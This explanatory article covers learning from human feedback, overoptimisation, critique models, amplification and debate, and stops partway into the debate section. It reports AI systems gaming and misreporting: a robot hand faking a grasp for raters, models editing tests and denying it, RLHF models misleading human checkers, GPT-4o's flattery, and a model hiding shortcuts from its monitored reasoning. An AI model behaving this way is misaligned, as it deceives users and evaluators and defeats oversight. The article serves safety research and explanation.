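# Scalable learning from human feedback as an AI safety research direction

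## How do AI systems learn from human feedback, and where does it fail?

Scalable learning from human feedback is AI safety research on how AI systems can learn what people want on tasks that people cannot easily judge, such as finding a hidden fault in a large program or weighing a research plan that will take years to produce results. *AI safety technical research*, a career guide that Benjamin Hilton wrote in 2023 and updated in August 2024, lists "Scalably learning from human feedback" first among the approaches it calls exciting. The guide is published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact. It defines a scalable solution as one that continues to work as AI systems improve.

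The one-sentence entry gives four examples. Two, iterated amplification and debate, use AI systems to help people judge work that is hard to evaluate. Another is an assistant that starts out uncertain about its user's goals and treats the user's choices and corrections as evidence about them. This gives it a reason to ask before acting and to accept being stopped. The remaining example is a loose family of methods for getting AI systems to report truthfully what they know, even when nobody could catch a false report.

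In August 2022, Hilton introduced an 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk whose summary listed technical research on safe AI systems among the promising options. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which replaced it in July 2025, places reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers use to fine-tune most leading models, under giving AI systems safe goals. It places debate under "scalable oversight". The profile separates the two categories because today's training methods might stop working once models become so advanced that people can no longer directly evaluate their outputs.

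### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but doesn't train it to be useful. Given a question, it may continue with three more questions, as a page of exam questions would. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, but people can compare two answers and say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a reward model, then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well on it.

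The work starts with collecting comparisons. The model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Developers then train the reward model, which predicts which output a rater would prefer. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed to give a single number in place of text. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to output y on prompt x. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns scores into predicted choices:

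P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output) across the comparisons.

Last comes the reinforcement learning. The model under training, or policy, writes outputs; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training looks for the π that maximises

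the average, over prompts x and outputs y, of: r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y when given x. The log ratio grows as the policy favours outputs that the starting model would rarely write. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. The reward model learned from outputs roughly like the starting model's, so its scores are unreliable for outputs that are very different.

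If one program has a score of 2 and another has a score of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 out of 100 raters would pick the first program. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 2 would give about 0.88.

Now suppose the first program is neatly laid out and clearly commented but crashes on an empty file, and most raters miss the bug. The second program looks drab but is correct. If 73 out of 100 raters choose the first, the best-fitting scores put it one point ahead despite the bug. The data contain only the raters' choices, with no test results, so nothing in them could correct the reward model. The reward model has learned apparent quality, which is how good a program looks to these raters in the time they have.

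Policy training then makes the mistake bigger. The exact solution to the objective above multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model wrote only these two programs, equally often, then with β at 1 the trained model writes the buggy one 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the one-point lead becomes a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and the trained model writes almost only the buggy program, even though 27% of raters chose the correct one.

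### First results

Researchers have trained agents on human feedback since the 2000s, but the version in use today goes back to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. The agents never saw the true reward. Instead, raters watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip that looked closer to the goal. As they did so, a reward model kept learning from their choices, and the agent kept learning from the reward model. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

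The Atari results were less consistent. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents did well at some games, but in Q*bert they never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of that game were too confusing to judge. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the rater to be grasping it.

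Five years later OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine outputs at a time for some 33,000 prompts. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Raters preferred the largest one to GPT-3 of the same size, 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When answers had to come from a given text, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

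Those gains were large, which is why the rest of the industry followed. But they came on tasks where a contractor can mostly judge the work by reading it. Even on these tasks, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by just one person each.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI model. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the best-known example, a model judges outputs against a written list of principles, and its verdicts train the reward model.

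### What goes wrong

The hovering robot hand is an early case of reward hacking, gaining a high score by exploiting errors in the training signal instead of doing the task well. Reward hacking happens with automatic scoring as well as with human raters. The evaluation group METR, quoted by 80,000 Hours, describes recent models that raised their scores by editing the tests or the scoring code, and that disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

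In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how much harm an imperfect reward model does. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

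The small models' scores kept climbing. The gold score climbed too, then levelled off and fell. One way of optimising is to have the language model write n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. For this method the gold score followed a simple curve,

gold score = d · (a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b. At d = a/b it has gone, and further optimisation makes the outputs worse than they were at the start. For reinforcement learning the curve was d · (a − b·log d), which also turns down eventually. Larger reward models held up better, and so did ones with more data; with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they barely beat chance.

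In their experiments, the KL penalty let the policy score higher on the small reward model at a given distance from the starting model, but did not measurably improve the gold score. It worked much like stopping the training early. This is concerning because the penalty is the standard protection against a faulty reward model, though they warned that the result could depend on the training settings.

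Gao and colleagues did not use human evaluators in their experiment, but Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues (2024) did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to check a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on questions about long passages and on programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each. Only the researchers had the correct answers. After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, even though the models had become no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 points on the programming problems.

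The outputs show how this happened. On the reading questions, the trained model defended wrong answers better, using invented or selective evidence and coherent arguments. Its programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones more often passed the simple tests that a hurried checker would write. Nobody had trained the models to mislead, but they were rewarded for approval, and a convincing wrong answer still earned it when they could not produce a correct one. The models were small and were tested on only two kinds of task, so the percentages should not be applied to today's systems. The mechanism, however, is the same as in the buggy-program example and does not depend on the size of the model.

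The best-known failure in a product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon noticed it praising almost anything they wrote, including bad and dangerous ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that was holding flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, as this kind of flattery is known, and released the update on the basis of the evaluation and trial results.

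A more recent case concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, which is harder if the model leaves things out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

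The run was small and was not part of any released model. In a similar Google run where the training signal had no access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly level, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI researchers had earlier found much the same thing, that training a model not to think about misbehaving can teach it to hide the thought and still misbehave. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

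### Which of these would better raters fix?

Some of these failures can clearly be fixed without new ideas, though the fixes cost money that a developer in a hurry may not spend. OpenAI dealt with the hovering hand by drawing thick lines in the scene, which let raters see how far away the object was. The participants in the study by Wen and colleagues would have caught many of the bugs they missed if they had been given a day and a debugger. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because it gave too much weight to quick reactions from users and too little to testers who had sensed a problem.

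Over-optimisation can occur even when the rater makes no errors. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model was right by definition, but the gold score still fell because the reward model copied the gold model's judgement imperfectly. More comparisons, a larger reward model, fresh comparisons on the policy's latest outputs, and stopping training in time all help. Better raters would not have fixed Google's run either, as long as their job was to penalise mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning, because they would only have applied the same pressure more strongly.

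There are signs that developers have made progress on problems like these. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But measured rates of cheating include only the cheating that a person or test can recognise.

Some tasks are too hard for any rater to judge, however careful, expert or well paid. Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate* (2019), a set of slides, calls this the training signal problem. Once AI systems pass the human level, their behaviour may be too complex for people to judge or perform. 80,000 Hours compares this to a dog trying to train its owner. The slides distinguish the training signal problem from the difficulty of stating human values precisely enough for a machine. Comparisons partly solve the (latter)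 problem of stating values, because a rater can recognise a good answer without being able to define it, but they don't help when the rater cannot recognise one.

The study by Wen and colleagues can be read as a small-scale version of what happens when a task is beyond any rater's ability, though its raters lacked time rather than ability. If the comparison is fair, training on such tasks would keep rewarding whatever persuades the raters, and their errors would increase, which is worse than making no progress. One large difference is that Wen and colleagues had the correct answers and could count the errors. Nobody has the correct answers to a task beyond any rater, so approval scores would rise in the same way whether a model had learned to mislead or to do the work.

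Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not judge unaided. Recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and debate all base the training signal on human judgement, and try to improve that judgement by giving the person help from other AI systems. It is hard to know whether to trust this help, because it comes from models trained in much the same way as the ones being supervised.

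## Can AI help people judge work that is too hard for them?

Paul Christiano and Jan Leike worked together on the 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. In 2018, each led a proposal for tasks that no rater can judge alone. Christiano's was called iterated amplification, and Leike's was called recursive reward modelling. Both methods train AI systems on work that people can judge, then use those systems to help people with slightly harder work.

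### Two ways to build on easier tasks

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes first training an agent, A₁, on a task that a person can judge unaided. A₁ then helps the person judge work on a harder task, for example by summarising a large amount of data or solving a small problem that the person has separated out. The person's judgments are used to train A₂ on the harder task through RLHF. A₂ then helps the person judge the work of A₃, and so on.

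One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel each time the agent's work needs judging would take far too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so people can train the assistants in the ordinary way.

The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than doing it, which is often true. For example, a computer can take a very long time to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but it can check a proposed trip quickly. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is no easier than giving it. They expect evaluation to be the easier task again if the person also asks for an explanation. The evaluation must also be complete. If no assistant checks the novel for plagiarism, training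 does not discourage copying.

Iterated amplification trains a model on answers instead of verdicts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the model X and the person H, and run four processes side by side:

1. H takes a question, such as which of two public transport plans is better, and asks smaller ones, such as which plan costs less. Copies of X answer these, and H combines the results into an answer to the original question.
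2. A second model learns to imitate H's part of the work, so that H does not have to repeat it endlessly.
3. The imitator and the copies of X answer many more questions together.
4. X trains on the combined answers, and the improved X supplies the copies from then on.

At first the model X gives useless answers, so it learns only what the human H can answer alone. H can then use X's answers to simple questions to answer slightly harder ones. X keeps learning from the team of H and several copies of X, which stays slightly ahead of X alone. If all goes well, X will eventually approximate a very large team of copies of H. This assumes that the team can do better than a single copy of X, which requires that hard questions can be split into easier ones.

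The first method trains assistants that help a person evaluate finished work, and the second builds training answers from answers to smaller questions. The distinction is not sharp. Leike and colleagues regard their method as a version of amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. This can be split into smaller questions. To find the position after 32 repeats, ask for the position after 16, then ask where an item starting there would be after another 16. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. Training on true answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that did the splitting. The experiment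 showed that training can remain stable even though the answers the model learns from keep changing. But the splitting was done by a program written for each puzzle, so the experiment offered no evidence that people can split real problems in this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged.

### How errors add up

Suppose someone has to judge a summary of a long book without reading the book. A model summarises 50 passages, combines those summaries into 5 section summaries, and combines those into 1 final summary. The person judges each of the 56 summaries against the text it was made from. If each judgement is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the overall judgement wrong, the overall judgement is right with probability 0.98⁵⁶, or about 32%. For it to be right 90% of the time, each of the 56 judgements would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

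Checking helps a great deal. A second look that catches and corrects half the errors raises the 32% to 57%, and one that catches nine in ten raises it to 89%. Using three independent judges and a majority vote at every step raises it to about 94%. But if the three judges share half their errors, which is quite possible for copies of one model, the figure drops to 56%.

The assumption that any error spoils the result is strict, since a wrong date in one passage may never reach the final summary. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models at OpenAI to summarise passages of real books, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. They describe this as an instance of both methods, except that a fixed program divided the text. The average book had about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, usually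 with two more levels above. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book but only minutes to judge a single step.

By the same arithmetic, a tree that large would produce a correct summary about 1% of the time. The actual summaries were better than that, though still not good. Labellers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5 and more than 5% scored 6, but their average rating was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book ratings were also clearly lower than ratings for any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating up the tree.

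Training on the whole tree did no better than training on its first branch. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they noticed that labellers agreed less when working from incoherent summaries. They would have liked labellers to go back to the original text in such cases. One obstacle was that their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, whereas today's models can read a whole book at once.

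### Critiques as help

Much of the later work still uses an assistant, but without the tree. The assistant is a critic model that reads an answer and writes down the problems it finds, and the person checks whether the criticism is correct.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at OpenAI in which labellers found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they were shown eight model-written critiques of it. Some of these flaws could have been false alarms, so other labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers with critiques found it 45% of the time, against 27% without. The share of complaints that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (71% against 73%). However, the models seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger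 models.

Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs and recorded what they had done, so that raters could check each critique against a known bug. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each program.

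Researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap is partly because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

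But CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than human reviewers did. People working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone, and wrote more thorough reviews than people working without it. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. They also did not test whether a model trained on the improved ratings wrote better code. They call critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling.

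People can find more flaws with AI help and still not judge the work well enough. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of whether the help is enough, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts use the model to do a task as well as they can, without expert help, and experts then grade the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version run at Anthropic, in which people could question a chatbot before choosing an answer. One task used exam questions from many subjects, and the other gave people five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words.

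| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate of expert performance | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored higher than either did alone, but still well below the expert figures. Those figures came from earlier publications because no experts took part, and the one for the story task is for readers with no time limit. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could provide for a task beyond human ability.

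The group's overconfidence is more worrying than its average score. On the exam questions where its combined confidence was highest, at 99%, its answers were right 81% of the time. A supervisor would be least likely to recheck those answers. Today's models would do far better on the exam on their own, so a repeat of the test would need harder questions.

### Critics of critics

If checking a critique is easier than checking an answer, checking a critique of a critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 university graduates on multiple-choice exam questions. People who answered school mathematics questions directly were right 66% of the time. People who compared two such answers reached 83%, people who also saw two critiques reached 91%, and one more layer of critique raised accuracy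 to 94%.

Much of the gain came from having more people work on each question. With the same total effort as the 91% result, a vote among people answering directly scored 82% and a vote among first-level critics scored 87%. On civil service questions, the lead over the best vote was about one point. The graduates then judged the output of Qwen models on questions that were too hard for most of them. Seeing the models' critiques as well as their answers raised accuracy in three of four tests, but adding the models' critiques of those critiques lowered it in three of four. When models did every layer, they had difficulty improving on their first answers.

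In other recent work, the critic is part of the reward model. A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers and then picks one, rather than only giving a number. Developers usually reward it when its pick matches a human label. The exception that Leike and colleagues made for yes-or-no questions applies here, since a guess between two answers is right half the time. Asking for a critique doesn't solve the problem if training rewards only the pick. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20–30% of correct picks came with flawed critiques, even in strong models. They counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match a human critique closely enough, so the figure may include critiques that raised sound objections the human had missed.

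To fix this, they gave models extra reward when a correct pick came with a critique close to the human one. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters learned better this way than from picks alone. The human critiques were hard to replace. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 73% of the time when it judged 49 critiques directly, and 92% of the time when it scored them by how well their main points matched a human critique.

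Human critiques are expensive to collect, so *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of them to train a helper model. The helper learns from 12,000 comparisons with human critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover. It then writes lists for 48,000 comparisons that have only a preference label. A critique that gets m points right, omits u and gets e wrong scores 2m / (2m + u + 2e), so an error lowers the score more than an omission does. The resulting reward models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, outperform models trained with earlier methods on seven benchmarks. On a task too hard for any human rater, there would be no good human critiques to learn from, and the helper would have to rely on what it had learned from easier ones.

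Two other projects train models to use criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards models for correcting wrong answers to science questions and penalises them for abandoning right ones under pressure. It leaves longer chains of critics to future work because they would need stronger judges. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses critiques from weaker models to improve a stronger one, which then learns to do as well without the critiques. The stronger model improved on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. This is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, though the critics were models, not people.

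None of these experiments ran recursive reward modelling or iterated amplification in full on a frontier model. Wu and colleagues came closest, using GPT-3 and a fixed way of dividing the text. CriticGPT came from a frontier model family of its time, but the work stopped after one step.

### Judgements that do not divide

Some judgements may not split into parts. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model that Wu and colleagues trained did not have the rest of the chapter and summarised this as a marriage proposal. More context would fix that mistake, but Wu and colleagues also raise a harder case, in which resentment builds up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary to mention. Every step in the tree could then be correct while the final summary misses a central theme. The 98% calculation does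 not include this kind of error.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the split only has to help a little, even if it is inefficient. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from their work. The copies can work one after another, so later ones can follow up on what earlier ones found. Human organisations outperform individuals on many tasks despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies of X would not have. Once trained, X need not reason in pieces, because it may find its own way to consider a problem as a whole.

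The last reply is weaker than it looks, because X learns to reproduce the combined answers. If they leave out the resentment, training pushes X to leave it out too. Splitting the task flexibly would help more. Someone who suspects a theme could ask about it in every chapter, which the fixed program used for the book summaries could not do. But they would have to suspect the theme first. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide an evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

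Critiques avoid part of the difficulty because a critic does not have to divide the whole task. A critic that has read the entire book can object that the summary ignores the resentment and list the passages that show it, so the person has to read only those. This works only if the critic raises the objection, and Saunders and colleagues found signs that models fail to mention some flaws they can detect. Debate is meant to address this by rewarding a second AI system for exposing the first one's mistakes.

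## Does it help a judge to hear two AI systems argue?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a debate game. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge less capable than either system decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie.

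### Ten rounds to a single number

Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries and the judge has time to look up only one. One AI system, the claimant, states the total, and another, the challenger, says it is wrong. The claimant must then give a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two add up to the claimed total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the challenger picks the half it says is wrong. The claimant splits that half in two, and the process repeats. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten rounds leave a single entry, which the judge looks up.

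An honest claimant wins whatever the challenger picks, because all its subtotals are right. A dishonest claimant loses to any challenger that can add up the entries. The judge does ten additions and one look-up, whereas looking up one entry at random would find a single false entry only once in 1,024 tries. (Irving and colleagues used the same halving to count prime numbers.)

The debate is short because it follows one line of argument and ignores the rest. Irving and colleagues give a less tidy example, about where to go on holiday. One side proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport service takes two weeks. Neither lists everything in favour of its choice. If the first side then switches to Hawaii, it loses, because by switching it concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

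How far could this extend a judge's reach? Irving and colleagues answered with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows like some fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³, and not like 2ⁿ. If a single AI system hands this judge an answer with a proof, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Debate adds replies. With H for the judge and q for the question, the answer is yes if

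there is a statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a statement x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, optimal play lets the judge decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win a game of Go under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves.

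The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may require unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies the right algorithm for the problem without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and they worry that people may side with a false claim because they already believe it.

They also ran a small experiment in which the debaters had more information than the judge, rather than more intelligence. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one each argued for a digit and revealed three pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name its digit in advance. The ledger example also depends on commitment, since a claimant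 that could revise its earlier subtotals could always avoid being caught.

### When neither side can find the mistake

Suppose each ledger entry comes from a long calculation. The judge can redo one of them, and the debaters can redo only a few. One entry is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The challenger knows the total is wrong because it doesn't match the bank balance, but when the claimant offers two subtotals, the challenger can only guess which half contains the error. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so the judge almost always accepts the false total.

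The judge can't simply side with any challenger that says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest challenger can say that about a correct total. Whether the total is right or wrong, the judge sees a long argument, a challenger that cannot point to an error, and an entry that turns out to be correct.

This is an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people. Researchers already knew that it could arise in theory, but the debates showed how easily people could produce it, apparently for every physics question in the study. A debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and supports their answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true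 or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano had found remedies for several other tricks. For example, to stop a debater from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, they let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater, which did not know how the debate had gone since. They had no remedy for obfuscation. Honest arguments looked much like obfuscated ones, because an expert's reasons often come from experience and become long and awkward when spelled out for a layperson. Two honest arguments they mapped had about 30 steps each with less than half written out.

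They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought the same limit probably applied to iterated amplification, which also splits questions into parts.

### Probabilities in place of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires the second debater to find the flaw. The first debater, now called the prover, still splits the claim into parts. The second, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses which part to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains points if the estimator's later probabilities are inconsistent with its earlier ones in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they are inconsistent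 in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's own check replaces the estimator's probabilities.

In the obfuscated ledger, the estimator says that the total is certainly wrong, and that the chance of containing the error is 1/2 for each half, 1/4 for each quarter, and 1/1,024 for a single entry. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing as the debate narrows to one entry. At the end, it can bet that the chosen entry is more likely to be right than the estimator said. It gains 1/1,024 of a point in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point in the remaining case, so its average gain is zero. The prover also gets a small opening reward if the estimator finds its answer likely, but it gets none for a total that the estimator calls certainly wrong. The prover therefore gains nothing by defending the false total, even though nobody has found the error.

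Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any prover there is an estimator, needing not much more computation than the prover, that keeps the rewards for lying close to zero on average. They also proved that an honest prover can earn a guaranteed minimum against any estimator. That second guarantee requires the prover to know the answer to every sub-question it raises. It also depends on how stable the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrongly assessed, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. With d rounds of splitting, the guaranteed minimum is

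1 / ρ^(d+1)

The ledger is a bad case. A total is right only if both subtotals are, so ρ is 2, and ten splits give a guaranteed reward of only 1/2,048 of a point, although the last round alone can earn a full point. Training would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal, about as many as if the challenger had picked halves at random. By contrast, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most did, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If the claim depended on every study being right, ρ would equal the number of studies.

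An honest prover with only fragile arguments may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer. They suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical steps and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

Other gaps remain between the theorem and a working method. The proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Ordinary training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The estimator must also have much the same knowledge as the prover. Irving has said that a stronger or very different prover could hide things from it. The main theorem in the first version defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

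In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained that first version in plain language and said that it did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. In a comment on their post, Barnes admired the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem, and did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Barnes seems right. The protocol usefully stops a dishonest debater from benefiting from obfuscation, but many of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wanted to rescue would still lose.

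### Can debaters learn the right answers?

All of this theory concerns which answers a debate can certify once the debaters know how to argue before the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) objects that debate is a training method, so theory must also address whether debaters can learn the right answers from verdicts. The paper adds that an AI system's advantage over people may come less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world.

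In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. A proposer gives an answer, a responder argues against it, and a judge decides. The debaters do not know the judge's rule in advance and never see the true answer. The researchers count how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

One of their examples has a single question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. If the proposer uses the first argument, the judge rules correctly whatever the responder says. If it uses the second, the judge adopts the responder's answer. A proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the second argument should therefore lose at once, because the responder only has to give the correct answer. But if training only requires the responder to limit its losses in the worst case, the responder may repeat the wrong answer instead. In the worst case it faces a proposer it cannot beat and loses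 every round whatever it does, so repeating the proposer's answer meets that requirement. The wrong answer then wins every round, and the proposer never has a reason to change it. On average, the proposer is wrong at least a quarter of the time, however long training continues. If training instead evaluates the responder on the losses it could have avoided, the expected total number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

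That change is not always enough. In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to learn the answer make at most one mistake. The judge's errors can also cause many more mistakes. If the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each guess, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes in the long run.

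Lechner and colleagues built these examples to show what can go wrong, so the examples don't establish how often it would. It is also unclear how to get debaters to cooperate in practice, because they would have to aim at the true answer, and a trainer who doesn't know that answer can reward only the verdict. The result about judges' errors is harder to dismiss, because every human judge makes some.

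### What happens with real judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In many of these experiments, the consultant must defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

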